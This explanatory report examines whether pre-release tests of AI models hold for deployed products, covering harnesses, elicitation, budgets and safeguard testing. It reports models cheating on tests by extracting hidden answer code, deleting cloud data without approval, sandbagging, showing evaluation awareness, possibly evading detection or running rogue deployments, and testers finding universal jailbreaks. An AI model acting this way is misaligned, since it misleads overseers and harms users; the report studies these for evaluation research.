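# Do test results on pre-release AI models hold for the deployed systems?

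## What is tested before release and what users get

Before an AI company releases a new language model, its own staff and often outside organisations test it. They check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it misleads the people it works for, and how easily a determined user can get round its refusals. A *pre-release test* is any evaluation that the developer or an outsider runs before the model is available to its intended users. In one such test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had GPT-5.6 Sol attack a simulated corporate network. Sol was the flagship model that OpenAI released in July 2026.

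Customers then received a *deployed system*, which is the released model together with the instructions, tools, interface and safeguards its users encounter. ChatGPT running on Sol is one deployed system, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex running on Sol is another. *Safeguards* are the refusal training, filters, monitors and account measures that limit what users can get from a model. On Sol, for example, classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and pause an answer while a separate check assesses whether the content is harmful.

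*Transfer* is the extent to which a result from the tested set-up holds for the deployed system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, says that Sol completed AISI's 32-step attack in 7 of 10 attempts. Whether a ChatGPT subscriber could get Sol to do the same is a question about transfer.

### Who tests, and what the results decide

Developers do most of the testing themselves and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats, and Critical if it could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI rated Sol and the two cheaper models in its family, Terra and Luna, High in biology and chemistry and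 High in cybersecurity, but below High in AI self-improvement. Each High rating required matching safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on these safeguards, and OpenAI then judged them sufficient for general release.

Outside testers supply part of the evidence. METR, which takes no payment for this work, studies what AI agents can do without human help. Of the 15 evaluation reports METR lists through September 2026, 12 came from partnerships with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The other three, all on Chinese models, were done without company involvement. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people in charge of it.

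UK AISI's job is to inform governments, though it also reports weaknesses to developers. It described its approach in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an essay written before February 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The institute thought the science was too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe. It saw the tests as a snapshot of what a system can do and where it is vulnerable, and as a check on companies' own claims.

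The American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, appears in most of the literature as CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the name used in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In May 2026 its parent agency, NIST, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the centre would evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. NIST also describes an agreement with the General Services Administration to support evaluation during federal procurement.

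### From checkpoint to product

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and developers save copies along the way, called *checkpoints* or snapshots. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risk, tested two pre-release checkpoints of Sol. Anthropic tested checkpoints of its own model, Claude Opus 4.6, from various points in training, as well as the final release candidate, according to its *System Card* (2026).

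Some versions that testers see are never released. In a *helpful-only version*, the developer has removed or reduced the model's refusals for testing. OpenAI and METR call a similar version "railfree". SecureBio tested a railfree Sol alongside its two checkpoints and ran the whole assessment with the biological content filters off, whereas ordinary ChatGPT users encounter both the refusals and the filters. Testing without these safeguards makes sense because a tester who wants to know what a model can do with a pathogen learns little from a refusal. The railfree Sol scored 85% on a benchmark in which agents reproduce published biological AI models, compared with 82% for the earlier GPT-5.5.

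For its own evaluation in June, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a railfree version, the model's raw chain of thought (its unedited written reasoning) and a guide to setting up the Codex harness. A *harness*, or scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and retries. Instead of the Codex harness, METR ran Sol in a ReAct harness, in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. So METR had the finished weights but did not run them in the software most customers would use.

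The software around a model can determine whether an ability shows up at all. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that a model may finish a long task in a harness that preserves its state and retries failed actions, but never finish it in a plainer one. OpenAI now asks outside testers of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, reasoning that users are likely to rely on it.

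Tests also differ in tool access and budget. *Tool access* means which outside tools the model may use, such as a terminal, a browser or a code runner. In OpenAI's hacking puzzles, Sol had a Linux machine with common attack tools already installed. *Budget* means how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), how many attempts, or how much time or money the model may use on a task. ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks, has a time limit of two hours in one configuration and six in another.

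Testers adjust all of these during *elicitation*, which means trying to get the best performance a model can give through prompts, harness, tools, budget or further training. To elicit Sol's best performance on a test of predicting which proteins bind to each other, OpenAI gave it three-dimensional structures, a computer and a browser.

When OpenAI releases a model in ChatGPT and the programming interface, it adds a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation to the system prompt, which the model receives along with the user's request. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests more safely on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface with no system prompt. Developers can also replace such instructions with training. OpenAI tested and shipped earlier models with extra prompting against overwriting users' files,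 but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid doing so and stopped relying on the prompt.

A product can also change after release. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. From that day, "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to two sets of weights. The cybersecurity results in the accompanying report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), came from "near-final, representative checkpoints" rather than the August models themselves. OpenAI justified this by saying it had added no new training meant to advance hacking skill between those checkpoints and the launch. It did not rerun the self-improvement tests because the new Sol performed much like the July one on several general evaluations.

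Where OpenAI tested both versions, the scores changed slightly. Sol's success rate fell from 7.6% to 5.27% on the protein-binding test and from 13.7% to 12.55% on a test of DNA design. With thresholds of 30% and 90%, neither shift came close to changing a rating, but a two-point shift could change the rating of a model near a threshold. Test settings also differed within the August report, where OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest available reasoning effort, to match the great majority of use, and its capability tests at the highest, to find an upper bound.

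AISI's early essay lists changes after release that might justify testing again, including fine-tuning for a particular field, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and new tools such as web search. The list also includes new agent frameworks from third parties, which can change what people get out of a model even if the developer changes nothing.

### Capability, propensity and safeguard strength

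Capability is what a model can do when someone tries to make it. Propensity is what it tends to do while working, whether or not anyone asked for it. Safeguard strength is how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Evidence about one of these is poor evidence about the others, and whether test results hold after deployment is a separate question for each.

A model's capabilities depend largely on its weights, so a genuine success in a test is likely to carry over to any product with the same weights, similar tools and a similar budget, unless a safeguard blocks it. Failures are less likely to carry over. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, because more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or a different scaffold could reveal more capability.

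Test results can mislead when a model *cheats*, also called reward hacking, by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of using the skill the test is meant to measure. Sol, for instance, extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR estimates it from more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR put Sol's horizon at about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It regarded neither figure as robust. METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based that judgment on other benchmark scores from OpenAI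 and on the long-term trend.

A model could also lower its test score by deliberately underperforming, which is called *sandbagging*. For example, it might answer chemistry questions wrongly because a high score could delay its release. Sol's accuracy did not drop when Apollo gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly.

Propensity depends much more on circumstances. OpenAI simulated Sol working on coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff and found that it did things a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5 did, though the absolute rates were low. OpenAI suspects that part of the increase comes from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts. It saw stronger effects under system prompts that emphasise persistence, so the same weights behaved differently under different instructions. OpenAI cautions against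 reading the figures as a direct measure of safety outside the company, where the work is different.

Propensity is also hard to test because of *evaluation awareness*, which occurs when a model recognises, or seems to recognise, that it is being tested. Apollo found that Sol voiced such a suspicion in 16% of samples from an alignment test, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Sol may have noticed less often, or may only have written the thought down less often. Awareness can lead a model to behave better than it would elsewhere, but it does not give the model a skill it lacks. This is probably one reason why methods for testing propensity are less settled than those for testing capabilities. OpenAI offers detailed advice on testing capabilities and safeguards but explicitly leaves open how outsiders should test propensity.

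A measurement of safeguard strength applies to one configuration on one date. To make it, testers need access to something close to the product. For Sol, four private firms used an interface that mirrored the product and gave them live feedback from the classifiers, which real attackers would lack. AISI had similar insight into the safeguards, and in every round it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity (single attack patterns that work across many requests), often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the specific vulnerabilities before launch, and each fix made the previous result out of date. AISI expects further testing to find similar vulnerabilities.

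### Errors in both directions

A pre-release test can make the product look weaker than it is. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test measured and what the same model can do with a better test setup. For example, GPT-5.5 performed better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts in context. A tester whose harness lacked that feature would have recorded too low a score.

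Products can have such advantages built in. R&D World reported that Sol scored 88.8 on a benchmark as a single model and 91.9 in "ultra mode", which delegates work to subagents. GPT-5.5 Pro was likewise GPT-5.5 with extra parallel computation. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generally treated the plain model's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's. That may well be reasonable for refusals, but it is harder to accept for capabilities, which the extra computation is meant to improve.

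Test results can also overstate the risk from a deployed system, either because the test environment is easier than the real world or because the product has protections that the test left out. AISI noted that its simulated networks were significantly simpler and smaller than real corporate ones. OpenAI ran its best automatically discovered jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0%, and after further repairs it solved none.

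Neither 83% nor 0% applies to every user. The 0% covers only that one attack, and AISI's jailbreaks appeared to leave Sol's hacking ability intact. Vetted security researchers in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme also work under looser restrictions than the public, so a test with the standard safeguards on could understate what Sol will do for them.

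## The arguments about what a pre-release test can show

A score describes a model at work under particular conditions, so an argument about transfer is an argument about what happens to the score when those conditions change. The conditions fit on one line:

*S* = *f*(*m*, *h*, *t*, *b*, *g*, *q*)

Here *S* is the score, *m* the model version, *h* the harness, *t* the tools, *b* the budget, *g* the safeguards and *q* the set of tasks. The tester chooses all six factors in a test, but in a product the developer chooses most of the first five and users bring the tasks. OpenAI warned in its February 2025 system card for GPT-4.5 that figures for the production model might vary slightly with system updates, final parameters and the system prompt. Whether the variation is slight depends on which factor changes and by how much.

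### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester gives an early checkpoint 100 hacking tasks, with one attempt at each, and it solves 28. The checkpoint runs in a plain harness with a terminal, a million tokens per task and no safeguards. The product has the final weights, a browser, a better harness, ten million tokens per task and safeguards. The table goes from the test setup to the product's setup by changing one factor at a time, with the same tasks throughout.

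| Change | Tasks solved | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Test set-up | 28 | |
| Use the final weights | 30 | +2 |
| Add a browser | 32 | +2 |
| Use the product's harness | 40 | +8 |
| Raise the budget to ten million tokens | 64 | +24 |
| Switch on the safeguards | 16 | −48 |

The test result is 12 points too high for an ordinary customer and 36 points too low for a customer who gets round the safeguards. Chance adds further error. With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, a score of 28 has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the tester could easily miss the two-point steps or find such steps where none exist.

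The order of the rows affects the size of the steps. Suppose the plain harness loses track of long jobs, so that ten million tokens would lift its score only from 32 to 36. If the harness changes first, it is worth 8 tasks and the budget 24, as in the table. If the budget changes first, it is worth 4 and the harness 28. Both routes end at 64 and both sets of figures are correct, because the two factors interact. The size of the interaction is what remains after subtracting the effect each has alone:

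(64 − 32) − (40 − 32) − (36 − 32) = 20

If one study measured the harness effect and another measured the budget effect, both from the plain set-up, adding those effects (8 and 4) to 32 would predict 44 instead of 64. The effect of safeguards also depends on the other settings. If they block three successes in four, switching them on at the start reduces the number of tasks solved by 21, while switching them on at the end reduces it by 48. A finding that the harness adds 8 points is therefore incomplete unless it is reported with the budget and safeguards used.

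The table's least realistic assumption is that the tasks stay fixed. Customers bring tasks other than the tester's 100, and for the outcomes that matter most, nobody can responsibly run the real task to check whether the simulated one represents it well. Testers therefore have to argue that results on the simulated task would hold for the real one, however carefully they handle the other five factors.

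### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook is mostly advice on how to set these factors. OpenAI thinks the right setting depends on what the tester wants to claim, and it distinguishes three kinds of claim.

A tester may want to claim that a model can do a type of task when the set-up draws out its strongest credible performance. For this claim, OpenAI recommends using the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably choose. The tester's report should give the tokens, cost and time spent, and explain why the set-up is a credible stand-in for the claimed capability. In the worked example, the figure that supports this claim is 64.

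A controlled comparison between two models needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with either one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance. OpenAI gives METR's time horizon as an example. When METR enlarged its task suite and changed its testing software, it reported the change and tested models again, so that differences between scores would reflect the models rather than changes in the test. However, a standard harness may lack a feature that one of the models needs. OpenAI concedes that a harness built for each task and each model would elicit more capability, but considers this impractical for now.

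Before claiming that safeguards hold, a tester should try the strongest credible attack the relevant adversary could mount. When AISI attacked GPT-5.5, its testers used Codex to build a harness that kept a working bypass pattern in place across turns and applied it to successive malicious requests. If they had tried only simple prompts and failed, they could have claimed only that the safeguards resisted simple prompts.

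These distinctions make METR's choice of a ReAct harness for Sol seem more reasonable. A familiar harness suits a comparison with earlier models, but results from it are weaker evidence of the most Sol can do for someone working in Codex.

OpenAI has a second reason, besides what customers use, for requesting a baseline run in Codex. It holds that a score does not measure the claimed capability if the harness or token budget prevents the model from doing something it could otherwise do. AISI's results on simulated networks improved by up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and they were still rising at 100 million. OpenAI wants testers to describe such a score as performance at that budget and to state that it is a lower bound.

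Testers should also read samples of the model's work every time, looking for problems that distort the score. Cheating raises it, as does contamination, in which the answers were in the training data or the model can look them up during the test. Refusals, sandbagging and broken tasks lower it. A task is broken if, for instance, files are missing or the scoring rule requires details that aren't in the instructions. OpenAI wants reports to state how many samples were invalid because of refusals and how confirmed cheating affected the score.

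OpenAI wrote this advice, and its own models are under test. It suggests the open-source version of Codex, its own product, as a possible common harness for comparing coding agents, but does not discuss whether its models, which it sells inside Codex, would have an advantage there. OpenAI also supplies the elicitation guidance that testers follow, and its communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on Sol. METR understood that review as a check for confidential material and changed no conclusions because of it, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

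The main advice in OpenAI's playbook is not obviously self-serving. Better elicitation raises the measured level of dangerous capability, and under OpenAI's own policy a higher level brings more obligations. The advice most convenient for the company is a warning that safeguard testers with too much budget may overstate a problem. That warning is generally correct, but how much is too much depends on who the attacker is, and OpenAI gives no figure.

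### METR's elicitation procedure

Specifying a minimum harness leaves open when a tester can stop trying to get more out of a model. In March 2024, METR published guidelines meant to settle this, mainly for tests of what a model can do on its own. The target is the performance someone could get from the model with a moderate amount of further work, which may be well above its performance as delivered. METR gives three reasons for this target. Someone may steal or modify the model. Many users will try many prompts and tools, and nobody can list them all beforehand. A developer might also have tweaked the model to fail a specific test while keeping the underlying ability, which is harder to do when testers actively try to draw that ability out.

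The tester uses two sets of tasks, a development set to practise on and a test set for the score. The tester starts with basic elicitation, fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal, then putting it in the best harness available. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in writing, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its context window. If there are several versions of the model or harness, the tester uses the best-performing one.

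Next the tester runs the development set, reads the failures and sorts them by how easily someone could fix them:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work almost everywhere. The harness cuts off the end of the instructions, say, or the model refuses, or it hands in an unchecked answer with most of its budget unspent.
- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept, or cannot use information from earlier in the task.
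- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and harms others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but a model told to hurry will make more mistakes.

The tester fixes all the spurious failures, tries in good faith to fix the others, and repeats the cycle. The practice phase can end once the tester has dealt with every major type of failure, or has dealt with the five most important types and new ones appear in their place.

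On the test set, spurious failures still do not count against the model. The tester fixes the problem and reruns the task, patches the run and continues, or records a success. Real failures count, and so do tradeoffs unless the tester decided during practice to patch them. An outsider can then read the transcripts to check whether the tester classified each recorded failure correctly.

METR adds checks for self-deception and gaming. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the tester fitted the harness to the development tasks. Poor results on easy tasks suggest weak elicitation. If excluding or rerunning runs lowers the total score, METR treats that as evidence of gaming, since fixing spurious failures should only raise it. Finally, the tester declares that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and ideally another team later tries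 to prove them wrong.

The last step, which METR describes in a companion protocol, is to adjust the score. The evaluator adds an allowance for what further elicitation or training could achieve, then compares the adjusted score with a threshold for the planned action, such as deploying the model or training a larger one. The allowance depends on the action. If the weights will be released, for instance, the evaluator has to guess how much other people's fine-tuning might add.

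On METR's 2024 scale, reclassifying some failures as spurious can double a model's horizon. Tasks at level *L* take a person between 4^*L* and 4^(*L*+1) minutes. The horizon in hours is 4^*T* / 60, where *T* is the sum of the success rates across the levels. In one of METR's illustrations, success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on the first five levels, and zero above, give a total of about 3.3 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. If a reviewer decides that some of the failures were spurious, and the last two nonzero rates rise to 0.8 and 0.3, the total increases by 0.5 and the horizon doubles to 3.4 hours, because the scale is exponential.

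METR said it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method or confirmed that the three types of failure behave as described, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". If a developer's team cannot elicit much better performance from a model in a month, METR considers that moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and general progress in building agents may later make improvements easy that are hard now.

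The protocol's one seemingly firm bound was that a horizon under one hour made a substantial risk of catastrophe unlikely. That bound is of no use for current flagship models, since METR's lowest estimate for Sol, on a later version of the scale, was 11.3 hours.

### When failure to elicit gives an upper bound

A model's failures in a test carry over to the deployed system less reliably than its successes, but a developer who wants to call the model safe has to reason from the failures. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what would make that reasoning valid. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely when nobody can be sure of their motives.

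Its essay defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields an upper bound on some measure of harm in a particular deployment. The developer picks the measure, for example the number of backdoors a model inserts into company code each month. It then builds a proxy task that resembles the harmful one, elicits the best performance on it, and extrapolates to the real deployment. The method relies on replacing an unknown adversary with a known one that is at least as dangerous.

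When the adversary is a person, Redwood calls the case human-bounding elicitation and thinks it fairly simple to assess, because it involves comparing the red team's labour and skill with the adversary's. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the lone terrorists who might use a model, and its members are probably more skilled. If the team cannot get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably cannot either.

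The argument requires a deployment to stay fixed, but real deployments change, as Sol's did when OpenAI changed the model's weights in August. Redwood proposes treating a changing deployment as a series of short fixed ones and repeating the evaluation as harnesses and training methods improve. This works only while the model stays secure on the developer's servers, because once the weights are public or stolen, the developer cannot withdraw them if the next round gives a worrying result. It also requires developers to repeat the tests, and OpenAI reran only some of them for the new Sol.

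The comparison of labour is also weaker than it looks. It has little bearing on a state-run weapons programme, and it doesn't account for a popular product's whole user base, in which somebody may stumble on a method that 100 contractors missed. Redwood replies that published methods reach the red team as well as the terrorists. That helps with the next evaluation, but the product has already passed the last one.

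The model itself may also be the adversary. Redwood calls the elicitation needed in this case generalization-bounding. It has to account for the chance that something in deployment unlocks behaviour the test never produced. One approach is to prompt a helpful-only version of the model. The developer lists the ways the model might underperform, then argues that helpful-only training removes most of them and that the rest are unlikely. An aversion to harmful tasks would probably show up throughout training, so training would probably remove it. But a model that deliberately underperformed only on a few strategically important tests could continue to do so after training.

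Redwood thought the models of its time were not capable enough for such targeted sandbagging. That premise now needs new evidence for each model. OpenAI reports that Apollo found signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of GPT-5.5's samples from a sandbagging test and in none of those from the control condition, though the model still answered correctly.

The other approach is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous skill and see how good it gets. For this to remove sandbagging, three things have to hold:

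1. A model that would sandbag on the test tasks would also do so on the training tasks.
2. The training signal punishes underperformance.
3. Whatever the signal punishes, training removes.

Redwood Research describes a way each premise could fail. A developer might split ten dangerous tasks evenly between training and testing. If collusion between models falls in the test half, training never corrects a model that sandbags only on collusion. The training signal can fail when human graders cannot recognise the best work, or when human demonstrations are worse than the model's own methods. On the research benchmark RE-Bench, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human participants, so training them to imitate people might have made them worse. The final premise seems the safest, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule and a few examples may be enough to teach it, just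 as a few examples are enough to remove refusals. But reinforcement learning rewards only what a model tries, and a model could avoid trying its best strategies.

Developers can partly test whether elicitation uncovers hidden abilities by training a model to hide an ability unless it sees a password, then checking whether elicitation recovers the ability without the password. Success is encouraging, but a model that came to hide an ability without being deliberately trained to might respond differently. The method also cannot reveal abilities beyond those the developer already knows how to bring out.

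Redwood's bound is therefore strongest for a secured model, a short period and human attackers with modest resources. It weakens quickly if the attackers get stronger, the weights leak or the model's own motives are in doubt.

### The assumptions behind a safety claim

A safety claim based on a test depends on more than elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list the assumptions involved in *Declare and Justify*. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI. They name three assumptions behind a safety claim about an existing model and seven behind a forecast about future models, and ask whether developers could defend each. Their answer often depends on whether the harm comes from people misusing an AI system or from the system acting autonomously.

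| Assumption | Can developers justify it? |
|---|---|
| *Existing models* | |
| Evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | Perhaps for misuse; much harder for autonomous systems |
| A model that fails the proxy task would fail the dangerous task | Potentially for misuse; unclear how for autonomous systems |
| Elicitation was adequate | Perhaps for misuse, if testers get more access than users; currently unclear for autonomous systems |
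| *Future models* | |
| Evaluators have considered routes to harm that will open up later | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for autonomous systems |
| Proxy tasks measure the precursor abilities, the ones expected to come before dangerous ones | Much the same difficulties as for existing models |
| The dangerous abilities really require those precursors | Not rigorously at present |
| Elicitation of the precursors was adequate | Much the same difficulties as for existing models |
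| Enough extra computing power separates precursor from danger for testers to notice | No |
| Evaluators track everything that raises capability | Perhaps, especially if developers must report honestly |
| Forecasts from the tests are accurate | No track record yet |

The worked example had to leave out the assumption about proxy tasks, which fails whenever a second route to the harm exists. If a model cannot write a certain exploit but can talk an employee out of a password, its failure on an exploit-writing test does not show that it can't break into the system. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers publish and defend their assumptions, and halt development where the defence is inadequate. A reader can accept their list of assumptions without accepting this rule. Applied strictly, the rule might stop a good deal of frontier development, because by their own account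 many of the assumptions cannot currently be defended.

METR put part of the idea into practice in its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5, for which it had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. METR also concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or models copying themselves out of human control. In November 2025, it judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was such an increment, with no risk-critical changes to its architecture, its training incentives or what it could act on. This is a reasonable way to apply one version's results to the next, but it relies heavily on what the developer discloses.

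### False reassurance and false alarm

Some critics of pre-release testing worry more that testers will fail to draw out a model's full capabilities and so give false reassurance. Others worry more that testers will put in unrealistic effort and make a product look more dangerous than it is.

Much of this disagreement goes away once it is clear what a test is meant to show. Barnett and Thiergart want testers to have fine-tuning access and models without safety training because the public has neither. This extra access is meant to make up for the many attackers whom testers cannot imitate. Such a test differs from the product by design, so its result is misleading when quoted as a forecast of ordinary use.

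The right budget for a test is harder to settle. In 2024, METR suggested allowing a model at least twice what a person's labour on the task would cost. It accepted that success at a much higher price could still be concerning, but observed that agents generally made poor use of much larger budgets. That observation no longer holds, at least in hacking, where AISI has since found gains at 100 million tokens. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost per success. A hypothetical model that succeeds on 2% of attempts at $50 each would cost $2,500 per success, which many criminals could afford. This calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences beyond the money spent. In a product with monitoring, 49 failures could get the account closed before the fiftieth attempt, and a test without monitoring would miss that.

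What a test can show also depends on the type of harm. METR scored its tasks by average success because a model gathering money and computing power without help would need to complete dozens of routine steps in a row. At 90% reliability per step and with no retries, it would complete 24 steps about 8% of the time. For building a weapon, one success in many parallel attempts might be enough, and METR thought such tasks would need something like ten times the budget.

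There is still a case for putting too much effort into a test rather than too little. METR argued that when a test result crosses a threshold, the right response is often to pause and build a better test before paying for expensive protections that may prove unnecessary. If the pause lasts a month, a false alarm does far less harm than false reassurance about a pandemic pathogen. Developers racing to release may see a month's delay as a bigger loss. The argument is also much weaker for ordinary propensities, such as deleting a user's files, because customers mostly want to know how often this will happen to them.

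### Risks that arise before release

In January 2025, METR argued that pre-release testing suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but that a powerful AI model can do harm before release. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, or the model may pursue its own goals while the company uses it internally. Even a test that perfectly represents the product comes too late to prevent these harms if it is run just before release. METR called pre-release testing likely necessary but "insufficient to ensure safety on its own". It asked companies to test earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and to put more effort into forecasting, security, internal monitoring and disclosure.

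METR has since moved much of its work in that direction. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed companies instead of single models, on a schedule not tied to public releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust. A test of a finished product could not have supported that conclusion, because it depended on the companies' internal monitoring and security.

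In the June 2026 evaluation of Sol, the model's misbehaviour was fairly overt, which METR took as a sign that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, the improvement might be genuine, or training might have taught the model to avoid detection. METR said that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot tell which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead.

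METR still tests models before release. In September 2026 it examined a snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Its evidence included task results, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. When METR (2026) published the summary in November, it referred readers to a newer study for its broader understanding of the subject.

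That study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on far more internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outside readers can check a benchmark score more easily than a judgment of this kind. But the scores are losing some of their value. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

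## Experiments that change the harness, the tools or the budget

When a tester keeps the model and the tasks the same and changes only the software around them, a lasting change in the score must come from that software. Researchers ran many such experiments in 2026. Some showed no measurable effect, while in another the share of tasks the same model solved rose from 3% to 71%.

### How a harness works

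A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program, and it remembers nothing from one request to the next. The harness makes up for both limits with a loop:

1. It sends the model the system prompt, a description of each tool, the task and the history of the run so far.
2. The model replies, usually with a tool call, such as a command to run a program's tests.
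3. The harness carries out the command and adds the result to the history.
4. It sends the longer history back, and the loop repeats until the model submits an answer or the run reaches a limit.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared three harnesses that programmers use. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and sends about 800 tokens of instructions with each request. Anthropic's Claude Code adds separate tools for searching and editing files, and sends 16,600 tokens. OpenCode, an open-source product, has similar tools and sends 7,000.

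The three harnesses also handle length limits differently. If a reply reaches the maximum length, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. If the history outgrows the context window, mini-SWE-agent ends the run. Claude Code and OpenCode avoid this through *compaction*, in which the harness replaces older parts of the history with a summary. In the AISI experiments reported in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the model wrote this summary whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens; the smallest context window among the models tested was 200,000 tokens. A model can lose details that the summary leaves out, but any files it has saved remain available.

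*Harness Engineering* (2026) also includes safety controls and the coordination of subagents in its definition of a harness. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of 13 coding agents, describes their designs as points along continuous ranges rather than a few distinct types. An experiment that swaps one harness for another therefore changes many settings at once, so it seldom shows which ones mattered.

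### Swapping one complete harness for another

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses. They drew 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work such as fixing bugs and building software. Each model attempted each task once in each harness, with a 15-minute limit. The instructions were nearly identical, but each harness kept its own tools, retries and way of managing the history. The table gives pass rates with 95% intervals and tokens per solved task, including tokens spent on failed attempts.

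| Harness | Pass rate, Qwen | Pass rate, MiniMax | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% (34–62) | 38% (24–52) | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% (36–64) | 46% (32–60) | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% (36–64) | 46% (32–60) | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

Pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points. The largest gap was between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax, and its uncertainty interval ran from zero to 18 points in OpenCode's favour. The other gaps were well within what chance could produce, but an experiment with 50 tasks could easily miss a real effect of several points.

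The harnesses failed in different ways, whichever model they ran. Goose tended to stop when it got stuck. OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong solution or used up its turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. Customers would notice the difference even if the pass rates were equal, because someone has to catch the wrong solutions.

OpenCode's recorded token use per solved task was about 40 times Goose's, but the true ratio is probably smaller. Goose's total works out at roughly 750 tokens per turn, less than the 800 that mini-SWE-agent sends as instructions alone, so Goose may not have counted everything it sent. Vats and Golev list differences in token counting among the likely causes of the gap. Liu and Han calculated the price of every run in their tests from its token counts. The most expensive harness cost between 1.03 and 4 times as much as the cheapest, depending on the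 model and tasks.

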